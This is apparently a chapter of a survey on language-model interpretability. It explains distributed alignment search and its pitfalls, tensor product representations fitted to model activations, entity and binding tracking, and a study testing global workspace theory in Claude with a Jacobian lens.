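The swaps described so far assume that the researcher knows where to look. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues used a tiny network to show how swapping individual neurons can miss an algorithm that is there. The network computes "and": its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

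$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The model answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. To test whether it stores $x_1$ separately, we use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's $x_1$ with the source's should change the answer from false to true. But if we replace the base's $h_1$ with the source's, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays false.

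The swap fails because each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs. The weights rotate the point $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden values back, the first coordinate is $x_1$. We can then swap that coordinate and rotate forward by 20 degrees again, which gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the answer is now true.

In a large model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it:

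1. Write down an algorithm. Choose one of its variables, a place in the network where it might be, and the number of dimensions to swap.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activations. Replace the chosen number of coordinates in the base's activation with the source's, then rotate back.
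4. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the algorithm's. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. After many rounds, measure the IIA on new pairs.

If the variable needs only one dimension, the swap is simple to write down. For a base activation $b$, a source activation $s$ and a learned direction $a$ of length 1, the new activation is

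$$b' = b + \big((s - b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

Everything perpendicular to $a$ keeps its value from the base. For variables that need more dimensions, researchers usually have to try several dimension counts, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many to use.

Geiger and colleagues first tried distributed alignment search on a small network that takes two pairs of objects. It outputs true if both pairs match (A, A, B, B) or neither does (A, B, C, D), and false if only one does (A, B, C, C). They suspected that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The method matched this algorithm to the first layer with an IIA of up to 100 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. A search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60 per cent. These scores are for the examples used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat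 too high.

Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The search found a subspace in layer 9 that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100 per cent. But a further search could split this subspace into a part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The subspace held the two words separately, and the model had apparently not yet worked out the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs, the same test scored about 50 per cent, so that network does seem to represent whether two objects are equal rather than which objects they are.

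*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this framework to the question about months and concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model calculates by moving round it.

### One mechanism for questions and clefts

In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is missing from its usual place, and "who" stands for it earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Many constructions work this way, including relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examines whether a language model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

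The researchers used templates for seven constructions to generate minimal pairs. For example, "I know who the man liked" can end with a full stop, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They then used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in Pythia's residual stream along which changing the activation would switch the model from one continuation to the other. They repeated the search at every layer and at each position from the filler ("who" in this example) onwards. Each training set had 200 sentences plus their partners. For the main model, which had 1.4 billion weights, each test set had 400 different sentences.

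In the most informative test, they learned the direction from six constructions and tried it on the seventh. They measured how much the swap raised the probability of the source's continuation relative to the base's. At every position in single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger on unseen constructions than on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. In the other, the model again chose between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object. Without this second control, the result could have been explained by a direction that only represents "a full stop comes next".

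The mechanism is not fully general. Swaps worked better when the fillers in both sentences referred to people, or both referred to things, even though this distinction doesn't affect the grammar. A direction learned from single-clause sentences also lost much of its effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence, and recovered only gradually by the second verb.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to fifteen languages, four models and three grammatical phenomena. Its controls used random labels, an idea borrowed from Hewitt and Liang. In one control, the model had to choose "dog" or "run" after "The man beside the car" or "The men beside the car". Directions learned in one language also worked in others, significantly better than in the controls, and worked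 best between languages with similar grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues had found features that languages share, and these swaps add evidence that models use shared representations to choose the next word.

### When the swap creates the effect

A swap can work even if the model never uses the direction being swapped. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

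$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Normally, only $h_3$ affects the output, because $h_2$ is always zero and the output does not depend on $h_1$. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 7, swapping along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden units from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, exactly what a successful swap should produce. But the difference between the inputs came from $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and reached the output through $h_2$, which is never active in normal use. The source's activation was natural, but combining part of it with part of the base's produced a state that no input would cause.

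They found what looks like the same illusion in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", the model should predict "Mary", and it uses the positions of the two names to do so. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in the feed-forward network of layer 8 that seemed to carry this information. Swapping activations along this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping all of that network's neurons made the preference slightly stronger. They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the feed-forward network's output. This should make no difference if the model really uses the direction, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent.

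A direction in the residual stream passed the equivalent test. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name, and the reduction was still 127.5 per cent after the same kind of removal. Feed-forward networks are especially prone to the illusion because so many of their directions have no effect. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space make no difference to what the network adds. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald searched in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely.

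In a published reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a direction found this way is still useful because researchers can use it to predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if control is the goal, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the "illusory" direction and the working one is arbitrary in the three-unit network, because the first becomes the second if we describe the hidden layer with rotated axes. They think the distinction is not arbitrary in a real transformer, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

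### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning a set of neurons and connections that might do the task alone. They tested each circuit by removing the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes, and could interpret each one as a sequence of logical steps in an average of about 536 ways.

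Starting from an algorithm didn't lead to a single explanation. "Exclusive or" can be computed in several ways, for example as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100 per cent, including matches for both algorithms. Larger networks had more explanations, though networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

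These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. The networks are also tiny, and language models may allow fewer alternative explanations. But Méloux and colleagues reply that this would need to be shown, and they found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

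They suggest several responses, including accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network, or demanding more of an explanation, such as an account of why the parts it leaves out don't matter. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. For language models, the safest conclusion from a successful circuit is that its components are enough to produce the behaviour. Other components may also be able to produce it, and Yao and colleagues found a second attention head that also carried number in Pythia-1b.

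### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof's main further assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, that any given output can be produced by some activation in each layer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps.

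The theorem holds because, if an activation identifies the input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from it. The map can then choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the network doesn't need to compute the variable itself. Large probes have a similar problem, since they can learn a task that the model never performs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the task with two names and tested whether Pythia models represent the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and it rose during training at about the same time as the model's accuracy.

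This is a reason to restrict the map, but the restriction needs justifying. A linear map will miss anything the model encodes non-linearly, while a more flexible map may find an encoding that the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even a linear map may have been doing part of the task, since it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Geiger and colleagues had already found in 2023 that rotations could raise the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a random network above chance if its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

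A better safeguard is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. If the map had captured how the model represents order, it should have worked for any names. The filler-gap experiment provides stronger evidence because it tested a single linear direction on a construction that was absent from the training set. However, all its sentences came from templates, so the direction has not yet been shown to work on ordinary text.

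Researchers can also avoid training the map on interventions. In their work on sentence roles, McCoy and colleagues first fit a hypothesis about how a model encodes a sentence, then use it to edit the encoding. If the edits have the predicted effect, the fitting process can't have created that effect, because it didn't use the results of any edits.

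## How do models keep track of who did what to whom?

To predict what comes next in a story, a model has to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Adding up the word vectors, as in the earlier "dogs jump" example, would give both sentences the same total.

Keeping track of who did what to whom is a case of the binding problem, the problem of how a network links the right pieces of information and keeps them apart from the rest. Psychologists and neuroscientists raised it about the brain long before language models existed. For example, someone who sees a red square and a blue circle has to link "red" to the square, not the circle. The problem also comes up in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 have different answers, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P".

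Adding labels for the grammatical roles doesn't solve the problem, because the sum of "cats", "subject", "dogs" and "object" is the same whichever animal is the subject.

### Multiplying words by roles

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, which describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, and the roles they occupy, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to its role, we multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other and arrange the products in a grid. We then add up the grids for all the pairs to represent the whole structure.

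Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. "Cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

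The sentences now have different matrices. To find a sentence's subject, we multiply its matrix by the vector for the subject role, which picks out the first column. That gives (1, 0), or "cats", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dogs", for the second. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

A model could also learn a separate vector for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 80 nouns and two roles, it would need 160 vectors instead of 82. It would have no vector for a combination it had never learned.

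### Fitting the formula to a network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy and colleagues ask whether ordinary networks end up with tensor product representations even though nobody designs them to. A model's activation is a list of numbers rather than a grid, so they allow a linear map $W$ and a constant vector $b$ to convert one into the other:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

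Here $f_i$ is a filler's vector, $r_i$ is its role's vector, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication described above. The hypothesis describes only the form of the resulting activation, so the network may produce that activation without computing any tensor products.

The method, called DISCOVER, is easiest to follow with a small network that reverses lists of letters. The network's encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector.

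1. Run the trained network on many lists and record the vector for each.
2. Guess which roles the network uses. In the list Q M Z, for example, the role of Q might be "first from the left", "third from the right" or both at once.
3. Write each list as letters paired with these roles, and put the pairs into the formula. Adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the results are as close as possible to the recorded vectors. The network's own weights don't change.
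4. Take new lists, give the decoder the formula's vector in place of the encoder's, and count how often it still produces the whole reversed list correctly.

For ten copies of this network, the formula worked at least 99.98 per cent of the time when the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list. McCoy and colleagues then tried four kinds of network on three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving lists. Average accuracy was above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other.

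Two of the comparisons make it unlikely that the formula fitted only because it has many adjustable numbers. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than the two-ended scheme, which had 21. A scheme that gave every letter the same role failed on all three tasks, but it worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task that doesn't require the original order.

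The researchers next applied DISCOVER to seven language models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They took the activation at the full stop, the first point at which a model has processed the whole sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For short sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the models' activations or the formula's versions of them. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar.

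The decoder sometimes reconstructed sentences better from the formula's versions of the activations than from the originals. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71 per cent of the complicated sentences from the real activations and 96 per cent from the formula's versions. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the formula removes the noise. The decoder had learned only from real activations, so they must contain something like this structure. But the formula starts from the exact words and their positions, so it may also restore information missing from the real activations.

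A new decoder can't show what the language model itself uses, so the researchers also replaced activations inside GPT-OSS as it did six tasks. These included arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code and turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the activation of every token at all 25 layers, except for tokens in the fixed opening of the prompt. With roles designed for each task, GPT-OSS did almost as well as usual. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

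### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can edit one part of a sentence's representation without changing the rest. After GPT-OSS reads "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtract the term that binds "clever" to the role of subject's adjective and add the term that binds it to the role of object's adjective. The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

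Edits of this kind usually worked. When GPT-OSS had to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective between the object and the subject gave the intended output 98.0 per cent of the time. The figure was 95.8 per cent for relative clauses, some of which also required a different verb ending, and 89.2 per cent for prepositional phrases. Across 31 types of edit in all six tasks, the average was 90.3 per cent.

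Editing the activation at a word was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Changing a word's role also required editing the activations of later tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread across more tokens than information about which words are present.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether an edit worked just by changing a word's position in the sentence. They compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth. One changes "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognises the librarian" so that the librarian is popular. The other makes the same change to "The dancer recognises the popular tutor behind the librarian". If only position mattered, each edit would also work on the other kind of sentence. But each worked almost every time on its own kind and almost never on the other. The difference was smaller for relative clauses, where a mismatched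 edit worked up to 61 per cent of the time.

The researchers also checked whether the model has reusable vectors for words and roles or a separate vector for each combination. They fitted the formula to sentences in which certain words never appeared in certain roles, then tested it on sentences where they did. For example, "scientist" might appear in the first set, but never as the subject. If the model stored each combination separately, the formula could do no better than assign the leftover words to the empty roles at random, which would be right half the time with two new combinations and one time in six with three. It did much better than this for all seven language models' full stops and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where it scored 43 per cent, below chance, in a preliminary test with two new combinations.

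For the full stops, success depended on adding a penalty when fitting the formula. In preliminary tests on three of the models, accuracy on new combinations was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. This complicates the result, but the penalty probably didn't create it, because DISCOVER failed the same test on artificial models that the researchers built without reusable roles.

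GPT-OSS had presumably seen these words in every role, so the test concerns how it arranges familiar combinations, not whether it can handle unfamiliar ones. Other researchers have found that networks often make mistakes when a word they have seen only as a subject appears as an object.

### A board as a set of bindings

A game board can be described in the same way as a sentence, with squares as the roles and pieces as the fillers, which makes Othello-GPT a useful test case. Li and colleagues trained this eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games and found that its activations encode the state of the board.

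*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes how Neel Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simplified this result in a 2023 reanalysis. Linear probes can read the board if their labels are "current player's piece", "opponent's piece" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". This makes sense because Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves for whoever plays next, and a black piece is the current player's on one turn and the opponent's on the following turn. To identify black pieces, a probe would have to combine whether a piece is the current player's with which colour is playing, and a linear probe can't do that unless the model has already combined them. Researchers using the wrong labels could easily have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

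The linear probes represent the board with 192 unrelated directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe structured as a tensor product representation, with one vector for each square and one for each of the three labels. It matched the linear probes' 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with their 98,304.

Most of this saving is little evidence about the model, because a probe with three labels depends only on the differences between their scores. Two directions per square are therefore always enough, which alone reduces the total to 65,536. The rest comes from describing each square with 52 numbers instead of 64, which is modest evidence that the squares share structure. A map of the square vectors is stronger evidence, because it arranges the squares by row and column even though the probe had no information about the board's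 layout.

Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit the model's activations, changing a piece's owner or removing the piece. The model's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors across 1,000 positions. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each edit, which makes a near-perfect score easier to reach, but the result is still good evidence that the model uses this representation to choose moves.

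### What is in Box 1?

Ordinary text also describes situations that change, as in the story of Ana's key. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found evidence that language models keep track of such changes. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster (2023) introduced the standard test of this ability, which researchers call entity tracking. A text lists what is in each of seven boxes and then describes changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple there from Box 0. The model then has to complete "Box 1 contains the". Kim and Schuster's work and a 2024 follow-up found that models could do this to a limited extent and that training on computer code helped considerably.

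A reader might do the task by imagining the boxes and updating the picture after each sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a picture in CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last word before the answer. Probes that predicted which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects that the text had mentioned (chance was about 12 per cent). Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time (chance was 50 per cent).

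Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects what the text says about the relevant box once it reaches the question, rather than updating a representation of all the boxes as it reads. They also found no sign that it processes the changes one at a time from layer to layer. The model might still have a complete representation in a format that linear probes can't read.

Othello-GPT does seem to represent the whole board, perhaps because it has to predict a move at every step and any square might affect which moves are legal. A model reading about boxes can work out where an object is after the question is asked, because the earlier text is still available. So a probe for the location of Ana's key might fail mid-story even if the model later answers correctly.

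This strategy can lead to mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles "remove the jar from Box 2" by attaching a tag to the jar that makes the model less likely to answer "jar" for any box, not only Box 2. We would expect errors if the jar were later put in another box. The researchers used the tag to predict several kinds of mistake, confirmed that models make them, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag.

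### Binding identifiers

To collect the right information, a model still has to match each object to its box. It can't have learned these pairings in training, because they first appear in the text it is reading. The best-known explanation, summarised in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), comes from Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. They proposed that the model gives each box and its contents a shared abstract label, or binding identifier. When asked about a box, the model looks for the object with the same identifier.

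Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers are vectors that the model adds to the activations of words. This avoids the original problem with addition because a transformer has a separate activation for every token. If it adds identifier 1 at "cats" and identifier 2 at "dogs", the two sums are in different activations and can't be confused. A model needs something like multiplication only when a single activation, such as the one at a sentence's full stop, has to hold several pairs at once.

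Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, asked what happens to the identifiers when the situation changes. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. The model might relabel everything straight away, or it might keep the original labels and apply the swap only when it gets a question. In the second case, when asked about Box R, it would start from R's identifier, 0, use the swap to change this to 1, and look for the object labelled 1, the sock.

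Their interchange interventions on four Gemma and Llama models favour the second account. Information about the sock goes directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes goes through the sentence about the swap and then the question. If the models had relabelled the boxes at the swap, information about the sock should have taken that route too.

Gemma 2 9B seems to rely mainly on a small number of attention heads for this task. With only 38 of its 672 heads working normally, the model chose the right object 89 per cent of the time. The whole model scored 100 per cent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 per cent, which is about chance with three objects. To test one group of these heads, Oh and Demberg copied its attention pattern from a prompt in which the answer came first in the list. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original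 prompt, rose by 6.79. When they copied the pattern from a prompt that had different objects but the answer in the same place, the score for that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a position in the list rather than a particular object.

### Three ways to find the tea

The identifiers in these experiments mostly record order: first pair, second pair and so on. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order isn't enough once a list gets long. They separated three possible mechanisms with pairs of prompts like these:

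- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers took the activation at the end of the source prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the model's run on the original prompt. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains.

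| What the copied activation contains | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses to find the answer | tea |
| A position: the second pair | jam |
| The word in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |

Models need this seemingly redundant pointer to answer questions like "Who loves tea?" The word "Tim" comes before "tea", and information can't travel backwards in the text, so the activation at "Tim" can't record what he loves. The researchers also checked that the pointer was different from the answer. They copied the activation from a source prompt whose answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the original prompt, and the model didn't output "cod". It did when they copied the activation from one layer later, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

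With twenty groups of words, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, suggesting that position gave only a rough location. The word in the question and the pointer were more precise, and models relied on them more in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also found separate signals for order and for particular words in the queries and keys of attention heads. Changing both signals shifted attention more than changing only one.

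Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each possible answer after a swap. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B. A formula based on exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all answers as equally likely. As they added more unrelated text between the groups, the signal from the word in the question weakened and the position signal became less precise. They suggest this could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

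### Reversed sentences in models and brains

In all these experiments, researchers looked for information about roles and found it. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) asked instead how much roles affect a sentence's representation as a whole. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. The sentences came in six sets, and those within each set reused the same words. One set included both "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

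The researchers used similarity analysis to compare the brain activity with several models. They also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same set.

| Model of sentence meaning | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
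| Five transformers, average result | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The brain figures are for regions that respond to language. A negative correlation means that the pairs a model represented as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers represented sentences with swapped roles as similar, much as the order-free average did, while the brain responses to them were relatively different. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure in the way the brain does. They stress that this doesn't mean transformers fail to represent roles.

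The comparison with the brain needs some care because even the best correlation is small, and the correlation between people's own ratings and the brain activity was almost zero. The transformers matched people's ratings nearly as well as the best model did. That model also depended on a transformer, since the researchers used GPT-4 to label the roles. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. The five transformers were mostly older systems designed to produce one vector per sentence, so the result may not apply to the internal activations of a model like GPT-OSS.

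Even if it does, it is compatible with the success of DISCOVER. We can see why by changing one number in the earlier example. Let the object role be (0.9, 0.44) instead of (0, 1), so that it points in nearly the same direction as the subject role. The two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.9&0.44\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.44\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Treated as lists of four numbers, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If "mice" has a vector at right angles to the other two nouns, "cats chase dogs" and "cats chase mice" have a similarity of only 0.5. By this measure, reversing the roles changes the representation much less than replacing one animal. But the two role vectors still point in different directions, so unbinding recovers the subject perfectly. The original role vectors gave the reversed sentences a similarity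 of zero, yet they encoded exactly the same information about who chased whom.

Information can therefore be fully recoverable and still contribute little to overall similarity. With this arrangement, though, noise in the activation affects the recovered subject about 2.3 times as much as it would if the role vectors were at right angles. Researchers could test whether real models work this way by applying DISCOVER to Fodor and colleagues' sentences and measuring the angles between the role vectors.

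They would also need to separate roles from word order, because all of those sentences were in the active voice. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* makes this possible by pairing sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. A representation organised by who did what to whom should put the first sentence closer to the passive version than to the one with swapped roles.

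## Can a theory of the human mind be tested in a language model?

Language-model researchers took the binding problem from psychology and neuroscience. They can also borrow a whole theory of the mind and check whether a model works the way the theory says people do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with global workspace theory, a leading account of why people are aware of only a little of what their brains are doing. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

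### Conscious access and the workspace

People can't describe most of what their brains do, such as keeping them upright or parsing a sentence. But they can report a small part of it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Researchers call this conscious access, or access consciousness. It concerns what the brain can do with information, and is distinct from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. The philosopher Ned Block drew the distinction in 1995 because he worried that researchers who relied on people's reports were measuring access consciousness while claiming to measure phenomenal consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something like conscious access, but take no position on whether it feels anything.

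Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and mostly separately. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace holds very little at once, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

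Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons could implement a workspace. Their version predicts that, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, the brain's response either dies away or spreads widely and sustains itself, with little in between. They call this self-sustaining spread "ignition".

Nobody designed a workspace into the transformer, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a set of representations with five properties that the theory associates with conscious access. The model should be able to report them, call them up when told to, use them as steps in reasoning, and apply them to many tasks. It should also do its routine processing without them.

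### From a small change to a list of words

They began by looking for representations that Claude could put into words, using the Jacobian lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer and a token. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the activation there would change each number in the final layer, at that token and at every later one. The resulting table of effects is a Jacobian.
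2. Average these tables over many pairs of positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad t' \ge t$$

3. To read an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, multiply it by the average table, rescale the result, and apply the model's own output matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

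4. Sort the vocabulary by score. The top words are the ones that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Averaging across texts separates what a representation is about from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if an animal is a spider. Strengthening the model's representation of a spider might add 2 to the score for "yes" and 0.5 to the score for "spider". If another prompt tells it to answer "no" instead, the same change might subtract 2 from "yes" and again add 0.5 to "spider". The average effect across the two prompts is 0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "spider".

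The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers, and in the last few they only predict the next token. The proposed workspace lies between these, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Even there, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

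Researchers can also use the directions to edit an activation. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they can swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Unlike an interchange intervention, a swap doesn't use values from another run of the model, so it may produce a state that no text would cause.

### Testing the five properties

To test verbal report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one run the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps put the new word among Claude's five likeliest answers 88 per cent of the time, although it had never been in the top ten beforehand. This is the least surprising result, since the lens is designed to find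 directions that make words more likely. In a second experiment, they told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, and strengthened the direction for "lightning" while it read the message. Claude named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought, so strengthening the direction did not simply make it say the word straight away.

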